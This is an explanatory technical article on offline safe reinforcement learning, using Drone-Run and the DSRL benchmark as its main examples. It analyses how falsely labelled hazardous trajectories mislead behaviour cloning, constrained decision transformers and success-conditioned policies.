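# Hazardous trajectories mislabelled as high-reward in offline reinforcement learning

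## Learning to act safely from recorded data

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to choose actions that earn a high total of a numerical reward. In offline safe reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour and must also keep a second number, the cost, under a limit. The cost represents danger, such as a collision, a car leaving the road or a robot moving too fast. The record lists rewards and costs alongside the actions, and the agent has no other way to tell good behaviour from dangerous behaviour. A mislabelled trajectory is a dangerous run recorded as rewarding and safe, which the agent can learn to repeat.

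### A drone in an avenue

A simulated task called Drone-Run has most of the important features of this problem. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) models the drone on a real quadrotor, the AscTec Hummingbird, and the task is to fly it down an avenue between two boundaries. At every step the agent receives a state, which is 17 numbers describing the drone, and responds with an action, which is four numbers that set the target speeds of the rotors. The drone can fly through the boundaries, and the only consequence is that the simulator records a cost. The simulator also records a cost when the drone exceeds a speed limit.

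*OASIS* (Yao, Cen et al., 2024) defines both the reward and the cost. The reward at each step is how much closer the drone has come to a target, plus a term specific to the robot. A faster drone covers more of that distance per step, so the reward in effect favours speed. The cost is 1 at any step where the drone is outside the boundaries or over the speed limit, and 0 otherwise.

Reward and cost conflict badly. When Gronauer trained a drone on reward alone, it incurred 18.4 times the permitted cost of 25, or about 460 steps in violation out of at most 500. Of the four methods that accounted for cost, only one got under the limit, and its drone earned 35% of the unconstrained drone's reward.

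### The constrained problem

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent turns states into actions. A trajectory, written τ, is the record of one run: the state, the action, the reward and the cost at step 1, then at step 2, and so on to the last step T. Adding up the rewards gives the reward return, and adding up the costs gives the cost return:

R(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T  and  C(τ) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

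In Drone-Run the cost return is simply a count of the steps in violation. The cost threshold κ is the largest cost return that counts as safe, and a trajectory whose true cost return exceeds κ is hazardous. The agent's problem is then to find the policy π that will

maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ,

where E[·] is the average over the runs that π would produce. Researchers call this framework a constrained Markov decision process.

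The limit applies to the average across runs, so it is weaker than it may look. With κ = 10, a policy is acceptable if it breaks no rule in half of its runs and spends 20 steps in violation in each of the others. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* that such a limit does not address violations at individual states. Their method estimates which states still allow the agent to avoid all future violations. Most work on false labels uses an average limit.

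The threshold κ is a limit on expected cost. If κ is 10, a policy with an expected cost of 11 is unacceptable however much reward it earns, while an expected cost of 9 is no worse than an expected cost of zero. An agent that instead subtracted cost from reward would accept another violation if the extra speed earned enough reward.

### Why the agent cannot check a label

Reinforcement learning ordinarily solves such problems by trial and error, which is often acceptable only in a simulator. Gronauer notes that failure on a real robot may break it or harm its surroundings, and all five algorithms in those experiments committed violations during training. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about driving, where nobody can let a learner try unknown actions on real roads. Offline learning avoids this danger by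 using existing runs. In the setting of *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the agent cannot collect more data, and the policies that produced the existing data are arbitrary and unknown.

Suppose a drone agent learning by trial and error in a simulator wrongly estimates that speeding has zero cost. It speeds, incurs the cost, and corrects its estimate after a few runs, provided the cost signal works. An offline agent that learned the same estimate from a false label cannot test it by flying, and further training on the same data fits the false label more closely. The only evidence against the label is indirect and comes from other runs in the data that record the true cost of similar flights.

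In robotics, a demonstration is usually an expert showing how to do a task, but here the term covers any recorded run, good or bad. Yao and colleagues speak of "imperfect demonstrations" when a dataset consists mostly of low-reward runs or has few safe ones. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns a safe policy with the help of "non-preferred" trajectories, which are examples of what to avoid.

A further difficulty in offline learning is that some actions are missing from the data. An agent can only estimate the value of these actions by extrapolating, and if it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. The standard remedy is pessimism, which keeps the agent close to actions its data cover. Keswani and colleagues write this as a second constraint, D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε, where π_β is the behaviour policy that produced the data, D measures how far the new policy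 departs from it, and ε is the permitted departure. Other methods lower the value estimates of unfamiliar actions.

Pessimism keeps a policy close to its dataset, which is a problem when the dataset contains unsafe runs. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that staying close to such data can break the safety constraint, while removing the unsafe runs can discard the data that show how to earn a high reward. Both problems arise even when the labels are accurate. When the labels are false, pessimism gives no protection against a dangerous action that the data cover well and record as safe.

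### The cost-reward plot

Researchers usually show such a dataset as a scatter plot with one point per trajectory, with cost return on the horizontal axis and reward return on the vertical. A vertical line at the cost limit κ separates the trajectories recorded as safe, on the left, from the rest. The most desirable trajectories, which combine high reward with low cost, are in the upper left. The upper right contains the fast flights that broke the rules.

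The upper edge of the cloud has a name. The Pareto frontier of a dataset at threshold κ is the best recorded reward at or below that cost:

PF(κ) = the largest R(τ) among recorded trajectories with C(τ) ≤ κ

Suppose five invented Drone-Run trajectories have cost and reward returns of (0, 200), (8, 300), (15, 340), (35, 420) and (90, 500). The frontier, which is the highest reward return among trajectories with cost at most κ, is 300 at κ = 10, 340 at κ = 20 and 420 at κ = 40. It can never fall as κ rises, because a higher threshold only adds candidates. If a sixth trajectory is as hazardous as the fifth but is recorded as (5, 480), this single trajectory raises the frontier to 480 at all three thresholds.

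The gap in reward between the best run within the threshold and the best run beyond it shows how much a dataset rewards rule-breaking. In the Drone-Run data of the 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues, that gap was 28% of the highest reward in the dataset, but it was only 4% in Ant-Run, where a four-legged robot runs the same kind of course. A learner that maximizes reward on the Drone-Run data is therefore pushed toward unsafe behaviour even when every label is correct. The same paper assumes that the data are clean and that some policy can reliably reproduce each trajectory. Unless both conditions hold, the best recorded reward within the threshold does not measure what an agent can safely achieve.

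### How agents learn from such data

Four families of method account for most of the experiments on false labels.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the action recorded in each state. It can use the labels only to choose which runs to copy. The benchmark of Liu and colleagues includes one version that copies every run and another that copies only runs whose recorded cost return is within the limit κ.

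A return-conditioned policy learns to predict the action that accompanied a given reward return and cost return. The user then sets a high reward target and a low cost target. The constrained decision transformer (CDT) from the 2023 paper takes targets such as 80 units of reward and at most 10 of cost, along with recent states and actions, and outputs the next action.

Other methods train one critic to estimate the future reward following an action and another to estimate the future cost, and adjust the policy towards actions with high estimated reward and low estimated cost. A Lagrange multiplier weights cost against reward. Training raises the multiplier while the estimated cost is above the threshold κ and lowers it when the estimate is below.

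Distribution-correction methods weight the recorded state-action pairs so that the weighted data resemble the visits of a high-reward policy that respects the cost limit.

The critic methods that recur in experiments include BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, which add a Lagrange multiplier to the older offline learners BCQ and BEAR. CPQ (constraints penalised Q-learning) also has a cost critic, but uses it to screen actions while the policy improves, according to *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). COptiDICE is the usual example of distribution correction. These families overlap. Hu and colleagues, for instance, train a return-conditioned policy and use reward and cost critics both to shape its training and to select its actions afterwards.

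### Scores and the DSRL benchmark

Raw returns are hard to compare between a drone and a car, so researchers normalise them. For a policy with average reward return R_π and average cost return C_π, Liu and colleagues define

normalised reward = (R_π − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = C_π / κ

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest reward returns on record for the task. (When κ is zero they add a small constant to the top and bottom of the cost ratio.) A normalised cost above 1 is unsafe. A normalised reward can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 if a policy does worse or better than anything on record. The 2023 paper multiplies reward by 100 and takes the extremes from each dataset separately. The later benchmark fixes them per task, because researchers may alter a dataset to make it harder and the scale should not move with it.

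Comparisons rank any safe policy above any unsafe one, regardless of reward. They rank safe policies from highest to lowest reward, and unsafe policies from lowest to highest cost.

The benchmark trains most methods separately for three cost thresholds and reports the mean score, which can be misleading. For example, a method whose drone always ends with a cost return of 20 scores 2, 1 and 0.5 at thresholds of 10, 20 and 40. Its mean is about 1.17, which counts as unsafe even though the drone stayed within two of the three limits.

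The benchmark is DSRL, short for Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning. It holds over 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks in three simulators.

| Simulator | Tasks | Trajectories | Maximum steps per run | What the agent must avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 51,709 | 500 or 1,000 | Obstacles and forbidden areas in navigation tasks; excess speed in locomotion tasks |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 15,384 | 100 to 500 | Crossing boundaries; in the Run tasks, also excess speed |
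| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 1,000 | Collisions, leaving the road, excess speed |

Drone-Run is one of the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, which pair four robots (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") with two courses, Run and Circle. Its dataset has 1,990 trajectories of up to 200 steps, and the highest cost return among them is 140.

To collect the data, Liu and colleagues trained several safe-learning algorithms under many thresholds, pooled the runs, and thinned out the crowded regions of the cost-reward plot. The datasets therefore deliberately include both cautious and dangerous behaviour. They remain in general use. Keswani and colleagues tested on them in the autumn of 2026, as did Hu and colleagues, and *DexDICE* (2026) used a re-curated version of all 38 tasks.

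For each step, the *DSRL* package stores the observation, the next observation, the action, the reward, the cost, and two flags that mark the end of a run. None of these fields indicates whether the reward or cost is correct. The simulator supplies the labels in the shipped data, so false labels enter when a researcher inserts them with the package's filter. The filter changes only the training data. Researchers score the trained policy in the simulator, which records the true cost.

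## What makes a recorded trajectory mislabelled

A trajectory in a dataset has two pairs of returns. The true pair, R(τ) and C(τ), is what a correctly working simulator or set of sensors would report for that run. The recorded pair, written R̂(τ) and Ĉ(τ), is what the agent trains on. In clean data the two pairs agree. A trajectory is mislabelled at threshold κ if

Ĉ(τ) ≤ κ < C(τ)

and its recorded reward return R̂(τ) is high. The run was hazardous, but the record makes it look safe and worth imitating.

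The definition depends on κ. A run with a true cost return of 16 and a recorded one of 4 is mislabelled at κ = 10, but not at κ = 20, where the recorded cost is still wrong but the run is acceptable. "High" reward is less precisely defined, and Liu and colleagues give no cutoff for it in their benchmark paper. A natural choice is the best reward return of any truly safe run, since a false record above that level outranks every accurate record of safe behaviour. A false cost is enough to make a trajectory mislabelled even if its high reward is real, as it may be for a drone that sped down the avenue.

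In an invented dataset of 1,000 trajectories, 600 are safe and 400 are hazardous, with cost returns from 0 to 80 and κ = 10. The highest reward return is 70 among the safe runs and 90 among the hazardous ones. If four of the hazardous runs (1%) are wrongly recorded with a reward return of 95 and a cost return of 5, the dataset appears to contain 604 safe runs, of which less than 0.7% are mislabelled. However, those four are the only apparently safe runs with a reward return above 70. An agent that copies all apparently safe runs equally will therefore rarely train on a mislabelled one, but an agent that selects those with the highest reward will train almost entirely on these four.

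### The DSRL noise filter

The four false records in the example follow the method of the noise filter in the DSRL benchmark. Liu and colleagues select α% of the high-cost trajectories and set their cost returns below the threshold and their reward returns to high values. They describe no change to the states or actions, so the data still contain the dangerous flight. Because the filter is deterministic, the same settings always produce the same dataset, and researchers can compare algorithms on identical faults.

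The benchmark paper and the 2023 CDT paper both describe α in three different ways. They describe selecting α% of the high-cost trajectories, which at α = 1% gives 4 of the 400 in the example. They also describe α as the portion of outliers in the dataset, which would give 10 of the 1,000. And they introduce it as the probability that a high-cost trajectory receives a false-looking label, in which case the number would vary between datasets, averaging 4 but coming out at zero about 2% of the time. Here α will mean the share of high-cost trajectories, because a deterministic filter fits a fixed share better than a probability. The ambiguity matters when comparing results, since an outlier rate of 10% could mean 40 false records in the example or 100, and the discrepancy grows as hazardous runs become rarer. Neither paper states how much cost makes a trajectory "high-cost".

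The two papers may also have tested different faults. The benchmark's filter changes both returns, as it did in the first preprint by Liu and colleagues. In the CDT paper, Liu and colleagues speak of labelling trajectories with high reward and low cost, but their description of the procedure mentions modifying only the cost return. If the rewards stayed the same, the test was probably milder. In the example, a hazardous run with a reward of 30 would be given a cost of 5 and look like an ordinary safe run. Only a hazardous run that had earned more than 70 would look unusually good, whereas raising the rewards as well puts every relabelled run at the top.

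The papers describe changes to returns, but *DSRL* stores no totals, so the filter can lower a trajectory's cost return only by changing individual steps. The papers and the package's introductory documentation do not specify which steps it changes.

Suppose a drone broke the rules at 60 steps and a filter must reduce its cost return to 5. The filter could erase 55 of the violations and leave five real ones. It could also set every cost to zero and then mark five random steps as violations, some of which might be harmless. Or it could divide every cost by 12, which would still give dangerous steps a higher cost than harmless ones but would be easy to spot in Drone-Run data, where every unaltered cost is 0 or 1. All three methods give the same cost return, but a cost critic would learn something different from each because it learns from individual steps.

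### False records and lucky runs

The first preprint of the benchmark describes the filter only as relabelling. In the 2024 version, Liu and colleagues add a second explanation, that a poor policy occasionally produces a high-reward, low-cost trajectory by accident. They model this by treating reward and cost as random, so a high-cost trajectory has an α% chance of being "lucky".

A false record and a lucky run are different faults. In a false record, the drone incurred a cost of 60 and the dataset lists 5. In a lucky run, the cost really was 5, but the same policy usually incurs far more. If 99% of its runs cost 60 and 1% cost 5, its expected cost is 0.99 × 60 + 0.01 × 5 = 59.45, nearly six times the threshold. A lucky run is unrepresentative, but it is not mislabelled under the definition above, because its recorded returns are correct. The numbers in the dataset can be identical in the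 two cases, which is why a single filter can simulate both.

Luck explains mislabelled trajectories much better in some tasks than in others. Liu and colleagues use this explanation to motivate the CDT outlier test, which they ran on Drone-Run. But cost in that task depends directly on the drone's position and speed, and the benchmark paper describes the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks as largely deterministic. A drone that speeds for 60 steps cannot finish with a cost of 5 by luck, so the relabelled trajectories in that test are best understood as false records.

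Luck plays a larger part in the Goal, Button and Push tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, where the starting layout is random. Liu and colleagues describe a robot in the Goal task that happens to start with a clear path to its target and arrives without any violations. This kind of luck is fairly benign because the clear path is already part of the first state, so an agent that learns to go straight ahead whenever the path is clear has learned something true. Luck is more dangerous when it comes after the decision, as when a car crosses a junction blind and no traffic happens to be coming.

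Several remedies work for only one of the two faults. If the cost is a known function of the recorded states, as in a simulator, an engineer can recompute it. This fully repairs a false record but leaves a lucky run with the same low cost. Averaging over similar runs helps with a lucky run if the dataset also contains the many unlucky ones, and with a false record only if the similar runs are labelled correctly.

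The CDT paper suggests a filter that works the other way round from recomputing costs. For environments with very random dynamics, Liu and colleagues propose estimating how probable each transition in a trajectory was, multiplying the estimates together,

p(τ) = p̂(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × p̂(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

and discarding the α% of trajectories with the lowest products. Here p̂(s₂ | s₁, a₁) is the estimated probability of reaching state s₂ after taking action a₁ in state s₁. This could catch a run that succeeded through a series of improbable events. It cannot catch a false record, because the formula contains neither reward nor cost, and a trajectory scores exactly the same before and after someone falsifies its returns.

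Another option is to stop relying on recorded returns. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns from demonstrations without per-step rewards or costs, and infers what is safe from a set of "non-preferred" trajectories. False costs therefore cannot mislead it. Whether such a method can deal with lucky runs depends on how people choose the non-preferred set. They would include the car that crossed the junction blind if they judged the driving, but not if they checked only for collisions.

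### Similar faults

Researchers use words such as "noisy", "imperfect" and "risky" for several kinds of data that mislead an agent in different ways. The table gives invented values for each kind, with κ = 10.

| Kind of trajectory | True reward, true cost | Recorded reward, recorded cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 85, 60 | 95, 5 |
| Tempting | 85, 60 | 85, 60 |
| Poor but safe demonstration | 20, 5 | 20, 5 |
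| Poor and unsafe demonstration | 20, 60 | 20, 60 |
| Small random error | 50, 8 | 52, 6 |

A tempting trajectory has a high reward and a high cost, both correctly recorded, so it can do harm without any false label. The term comes from earlier work on safe reinforcement learning, which called a problem tempting if some unsafe policy earns a high reward. Liu and colleagues built "tempting" datasets by discarding runs that were in the top half of rewards and the lower half of the cost range, which left high rewards mainly at high cost. Policies trained on these datasets in Bullet-Safety-Gym usually had high reward and high cost. When they instead discarded the high-reward runs from the upper half of the cost range, costs tended to fall.

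The recorded cost of a tempting trajectory gives the agent the information it needs to reject the behaviour, and an agent that gives more weight to cost will be less inclined to copy it. Giving more weight to cost does not help with a mislabelled trajectory, because its low recorded cost makes the agent more inclined to copy it. A tempting trajectory becomes a mislabelled one when somebody loses or falsifies its cost.

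Poor demonstrations can be useful if they are labelled accurately, because they show an agent what to avoid. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) divides a dataset into desirable trajectories, which are safe and earn a high reward, and undesirable ones, which are either unsafe or safe with a low reward. The agent then learns to favour behaviour that a classifier scores as desirable. If the division relies on recorded returns, however, a hazardous trajectory mislabelled as high-reward is grouped with the desirable ones.

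Random error spread evenly over the dataset is usually less dangerous than mislabelling. Suppose each recorded cost return is off by at most 3 in either direction. Only runs with true costs between 7 and 13 can then end up on the wrong side of κ = 10, and some of them are safe runs that now look hazardous. Over many runs the errors largely cancel. The filter's errors all point the same way and can be very large. Even so, they barely affect the average. If the four relabelled runs in the example each had a true cost of 60, the mean recorded cost of the 400 hazardous runs falls by 4 × 55 / 400 = 0.55. The damage is concentrated among the apparently best runs, where an agent seeking high reward will look. (Even random error is not entirely innocent here, because the run with the best recorded returns is likely to be one whose errors were favourable.)

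Deliberate poisoning can produce exactly the same record as an accident. But an attacker can choose to alter the trajectories that do the most damage, so a method that copes with randomly chosen outliers may still fail against an attacker.

### Borderline cases

A failed collision sensor is perhaps the most realistic source of mislabelling. Suppose a car in the MetaDrive driving simulator spends 12 steps in collision and another 4 speeding, for a true cost of 16. If the collision sensor has failed, the recorded cost is only 4. At κ = 10, the trajectory is mislabelled if the car also made enough progress to earn a high reward.

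Unlike the DSRL filter, the sensor fails on every run until somebody repairs it, so all of that car's collisions go unrecorded. This produces a cluster of false records that are consistent with one another, with few accurate records of similar driving to contradict them. Tests that scatter false labels over 1% of hazardous runs reveal little about this situation. If the car was slow, its trajectory has a false cost but not a high reward, so it falls outside the definition, but it can still do harm because a behaviour-cloning method that copies every apparently safe run will copy it.

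A hazardous run with a false reward but an accurate cost does not count as mislabelled, because the cost still shows that it broke the limit. For example, a run might earn 50 but be recorded with a reward of 95 and its real cost of 60. A method that handles the constraint well can reject this run, though the inflated reward makes that harder. If the run was safe and only its reward was false, copying it may worsen the agent's performance, but it does not make the agent less safe.

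The hardest case is a car that crosses a junction blind and hits nothing. If the cost function counts only collisions, the true cost is zero, so the record is correct and the trajectory is lucky rather than mislabelled. One could object that a good cost function would count the risk as well as the crash, which would make the true cost high and the trajectory mislabelled. The question rarely arises in simulated experiments, because researchers take the simulator's cost function as the truth. On real roads, someone has to decide what counts as a cost, and a dataset with no recording errors can still omit a danger.

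### A dataset that looks easier than it is

Liu and colleagues use a quantity called ε to describe how difficult a dataset is. It compares the Pareto frontier PF(κ) with the best reward among trajectories with cost at or above κ, which they call the inverse Pareto frontier, IPF(κ):

ε = PF(κ) − IPF(κ)

A dataset with this value is called ε-reducible. The most rewarding runs are hazardous when ε is negative and safe when it is positive. In the positive case, the problem may reduce to ordinary reward-seeking with no constraint. Liu and colleagues conjecture that a smaller ε makes a problem harder, though they compare values only within a single task. At κ = 10, ε divided by the highest reward in the dataset is −0.208 for Drone-Circle and −0.005 for Car-Run.

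To test the conjecture, they removed the hazardous high-reward trajectories from two datasets. This raised the normalised ε from −0.281 to 0.102 in Drone-Run and from −0.040 to 0.189 in Ant-Run. They then trained three offline methods that ignore cost: BCQ, BEAR and the decision transformer, which CDT extends. The table shows each method's normalised cost, averaged over the two tasks.

| Method | Full data (negative ε) | Reduced data (positive ε) |
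|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 3.58 | 0.97 |
| BCQ | 4.20 | 0.85 |
| BEAR | 1.08 | 0.28 |

All three averages fell below the limit of 1, although BCQ exceeded it on Ant-Run (1.19) and the decision transformer narrowly exceeded it on Drone-Run (1.03). So with clean data, a positive ε is a reasonable sign that seeking reward alone will be nearly safe.

Mislabelling can also make ε positive, but for the opposite reason. In the running example, the correctly labelled dataset has ε = 70 − 90 = −20. If four hazardous runs are recorded with a reward of 95 and a cost of 5, the highest reward among apparently safe runs becomes 95. The highest reward recorded beyond the threshold is still 90, as long as that run is not one of the four, so ε becomes 95 − 90 = +5. Even one such false record would make the dataset look solvable without any attention to cost.

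Liu and colleagues deleted trajectories instead of mislabelling them. Deleting every hazardous run with a reward above 65 from the honest dataset would also give ε = 70 − 65 = +5, if the best remaining hazardous run earned exactly 65. But an agent maximising reward on the reduced dataset would aim for a run that really was safe, while on the mislabelled dataset it would aim for one of the four hazardous runs.

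Liu and colleagues warn that ε may not describe noisy datasets well, because these can include outliers with improbably high rewards and low costs. They give the same warning about very random tasks with lucky starting conditions. A positive ε is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is easy to learn from safely, unless there is an independent reason to trust the dataset's labels.

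## How false labels affect imitation and return-conditioned policies

The harm from a few false labels depends on how strongly training favours runs with high recorded rewards. This is clearest in behaviour cloning and return-conditioned policies, because both learn by copying recorded actions.

### Choosing what to copy

An agent that clones all 1,000 runs in the running example never uses the labels. The 400 hazardous runs make up 40% of its training data whether or not four of them are falsely recorded with a reward of 95 and a cost of 5, so it copies hazards in proportion to their number. When Liu and colleagues tried this kind of cloning on five clean Bullet-Safety-Gym datasets, the normalised cost averaged 1.03 and ranged from 0.01 in Car-Run to 2.81 in Drone-Circle.

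An agent that clones only the 604 apparently safe runs learns from a set in which just 0.66% are mislabelled. On the clean datasets, this filter cut the average normalised cost to 0.39 and made all five tasks safe. It also lowered the reward, which fell from 50 to 33 in Drone-Run on a scale where 100 is the best recorded run. Selecting only safe runs that also earned a high reward is meant to reduce this loss.

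A request for a reward of 95 at low cost goes to the other extreme, because it matches only the four mislabelled runs. Most reward targets fall in between. Let h be the share of hazardous runs in the dataset, α the share of those runs with false labels, and q the share of safe runs that truly reach the reward target. As fractions of the whole dataset, the selected runs consist of αh mislabelled runs and q(1 − h) safe ones, so

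hazardous share of the selected data = αh / (αh + q(1 − h))

With h = 0.4, α = 0.01 and q = 0.02, the share is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.012), or 25%. The table shows how it changes with the reward target when the number of mislabelled runs stays at four.

| Safe runs that reach the target | q | Hazardous share of selected runs |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 0.66% |
| 60 | 0.1 | 6.25% |
| 12 | 0.02 | 25% |
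| 4 | 0.0067 | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Suppose hazardous runs have a true cost of 60 and safe runs a true cost of 5. If 25% of the selected runs were hazardous, a policy that reproduced the selected runs in proportion would have an expected cost of 18.75, nearly twice the threshold of 10. It would exceed the threshold whenever the hazardous share was above 1/11, which happens when fewer than 40 safe runs reach the target.

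These calculated figures assume that every mislabelled run meets the reward target and that every other hazardous run is labelled correctly and so excluded. They also assume that all runs are equally long and count equally in training. If the 1% outlier rate were a share of the whole dataset instead of the hazardous runs, hazardous runs would make up 45% of the selected data.

### From runs to actions

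The formula counts runs, but a policy chooses one action at a time. A neural network also fits a function to all its data and generalises between similar states and similar targets, rather than looking up matching runs.

Generalisation can reduce the problem. Many steps of a hazardous flight may be harmless to copy. A network conditioned on a reward of 95 and a cost of 5 also draws on what it learned from the many correctly labelled runs with rewards of 60 or 70 at similar costs. If it cannot distinguish sharply between these targets, the correctly labelled runs dilute the influence of the four false ones.

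It can also make things worse. If the 12 safe runs and four mislabelled ones all start from similar states, a quarter of the selected examples there lead to speeding. Once the drone is flying fast, the only selected examples that cover its state come from the four mislabelled flights, so it can keep speeding for the rest of the run. The network may also generalize the speeding to starting positions that none of the four flights covered. We cannot tell from the formula which effect is larger.

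### The Constrained Decision Transformer

CDT learns from every run and leaves the selection to its inputs. It is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences. At step t of a run, it receives the reward and the cost still to come,

R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T  and  C_t = c_t + c_{t+1} + … + c_T

It also receives the current state, along with the same quantities and the actions from the preceding steps. Liu and colleagues used a window of ten steps in their experiments. The policy outputs a normal distribution over actions, from which the agent draws one.

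Training minimises the average, over the recorded data, of

−log π(a | o) − λH[π(· | o)]

where o stands for all the inputs, a is the recorded action, H is the entropy (a measure of how spread out the distribution is) and λ sets its weight. The logarithm term falls as the model gives the recorded action a higher probability. The entropy term keeps the distribution from becoming too narrow.

Reward and cost affect this loss only as inputs, and the loss does not compare dangerous actions with safer ones. A false label therefore leaves the recorded action unchanged but pairs it with the wrong combination of reward and cost, so the model learns to speed when 95 units of reward and 5 of cost remain.

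At deployment, the user sets the initial targets, and after each step the program subtracts the reward the agent received and the cost it incurred. This gives CDT some feedback that plain cloning lacks. If a drone with a cost target of 5 copies a mislabelled flight, its remaining target soon turns negative. No recorded run contains a negative cost target, so the drone's behaviour from then on depends on how the network extrapolates. If the deployed drone has the same broken sensor that produced the false record, the cost target never falls and the drone's behaviour is not corrected.

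### How augmentation can multiply one false record

CDT needs further training for requests that no run can satisfy. If the best safe reward is 70 and a user asks for 85 at a cost of 10, the policy may pursue the reward and break the limit. Liu and colleagues observed this when they held the cost target fixed and raised the reward target. Their remedy is to add artificial runs to the dataset, each made as follows:

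1. Draw a cost target at random between the lowest and highest costs in the dataset.
2. Draw a reward target above the best recorded reward at that cost.
3. Find the run with the highest recorded reward among those within the cost target.
4. Copy its states and actions, but shift its remaining rewards and costs so that they start at the two targets.

If the best run has a reward of 70 and a cost of 8, and the targets are 85 and 10, the augmentation adds 15 to the copy's remaining reward at every step and 2 to its remaining cost. The copy's label is deliberately false, but its actions come from a safe run, so the model learns to produce the best safe behaviour available when the targets are impossible. On the clean datasets, removing this augmentation raised CDT's average normalised cost from 0.72 to 1.54 and made it unsafe on all five tasks.

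The method depends on the selected run being safe. In the running example, a run recorded as (95, 5) has the highest reward in the dataset, so step 3 selects it for every cost target from 5 to 80. Since step 1 draws targets evenly between 0 and 80, about 94% of the artificial runs (75/80) would be copies of a dangerous flight. Adding 1,000 artificial runs to the original 1,000 would raise the share of runs that pair dangerous actions with a false label from 0.4% to about 47%. A single false record is enough to do this. Correctly labelled runs would still supply the examples for cost targets below 5, but not for a user's request for the full allowance of 10.

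That 94% is a calculation for the plain algorithm. Liu and colleagues recognised the weakness and added two defences. All their published results on noisy data use one of them.

### Luck mistaken for skill

Asking a return-conditioned policy for a high return works if the recorded actions caused that return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that it can fail badly if the return came from chance. The paper's simplest example is a gambling task with a single decision among three actions, each taken in a third of the data. One action always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5, so it must lose an average of 6 the other half.

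A policy asked for a return of 1 copies the runs that earned 1. For every two of these that took the certain payment, one took the gamble and won. The policy therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data would not help, because the ratio would stay the same. The losing runs are the evidence against gambling, but conditioning on the requested return excludes them because their returns are different.

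The paper also proves that, with unlimited data, a policy consistently achieves a requested outcome only if knowing that outcome gives no extra information about how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. The gambling task does not meet this condition, because knowing that the return was 1 reveals that the gamble paid off.

Paster and colleagues tested this on tasks where the best possible average score was 1. The decision transformer scored −0.02 on the gambling task, 0.80 on Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent and 0.57 on the puzzle game 2048. Their method, ESPER, groups runs so that a run's group is independent of chance events, then conditions on the group's average return. It scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.81 on the same tasks.

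The argument also applies to false records if one treats the faulty recorder as part of the environment. If a fast flight is labelled (95, 5), the recorder failed. The 396 hazardous runs with accurate costs are the evidence against fast flight, and a request for (95, 5) excludes them just as a request for 1 excludes the losing gambles. A false record is worse in one respect, because the gambler sometimes wins, whereas a drone that exactly repeats a mislabelled flight in a deterministic task incurs the true cost every time.

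Averaging over groups could help here too, because four false labels barely change the average recorded cost of 400 hazardous flights. This extrapolates from the paper, which deals with rewards and does not test false labels. Averaging would also fail if the same fault affected the whole group.

### When copying success improves a policy

A more favourable analysis comes from Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Success conditioning means keeping the runs that succeeded and imitating their actions. If π₀ is the policy that produced the data, Bayes' rule gives the new policy as

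π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the probability of success after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average probability of success from that state. Actions that succeed more often than average become more common.

Russo proves that this policy succeeds at least as often as the original from every state. The relative gain is at least the variance of Q across the recorded actions divided by V². The policy changes little when the actions have similar success rates. For example, if two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of conditioning raises the overall success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. The method also tends to avoid actions that were rare in the data, but this does not protect against fast flight when 40% of the runs contain it.

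This guarantee is consistent with the gambling example. If success means a return of exactly 1, the original policy succeeds half the time and the conditioned policy succeeds five times in six, so the success rate rises as the theorem requires. The conditioned policy's average return is still negative because getting a return of exactly 1 as often as possible is a different goal from maximizing the average return.

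The guarantee therefore assumes that the label used to select runs measures the success that matters at deployment. A false label violates this assumption. Suppose a drone chooses once between slow flight, taken in 60% of the data, and fast flight, taken in 40%. Success means reaching the reward target safely, which happens in 2% of slow flights and never in fast ones. With accurate labels, success conditioning eliminates fast flight. If 1% of fast flights are falsely recorded as successes, the new policy flies fast 25% of the time, as the concentration formula predicts.

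That is still below the 40% in the original data. Rearranging the formula shows that conditioning makes the policy more hazardous than the data only when α > q, that is, when hazardous runs get false labels at a higher rate than safe runs reach the target. If 3% of fast flights had false labels, for example, the policy would fly fast half the time. An ambitious target is dangerous because few safe runs reach it, which makes q small.

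Russo derives a more general result for imperfect success labels. The improvement they give in a state, as a fraction of what accurate labels would give, is

√(Ĩ / I) × correlation

Here I is the variance of Q divided by V², Ĩ is the same quantity calculated from the imperfect labels, and the correlation is between the true and apparent advantages of the actions. In the drone example with α = 1%, the policy gets 37.5% of the improvement available from accurate labels. When α exceeds q, the correlation is negative and the true success rate falls.

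False labels also undermine Russo's proposed diagnostic, which measures improvement by the size of the policy change. No safe run reaches a target of 95, so conditioning on that target moves the policy from 40% fast flight to 100%. The true success rate stays at zero, but the apparent rate rises from 0.4% to 1%, a relative gain of 150%, and the policy change indicates the same gain.

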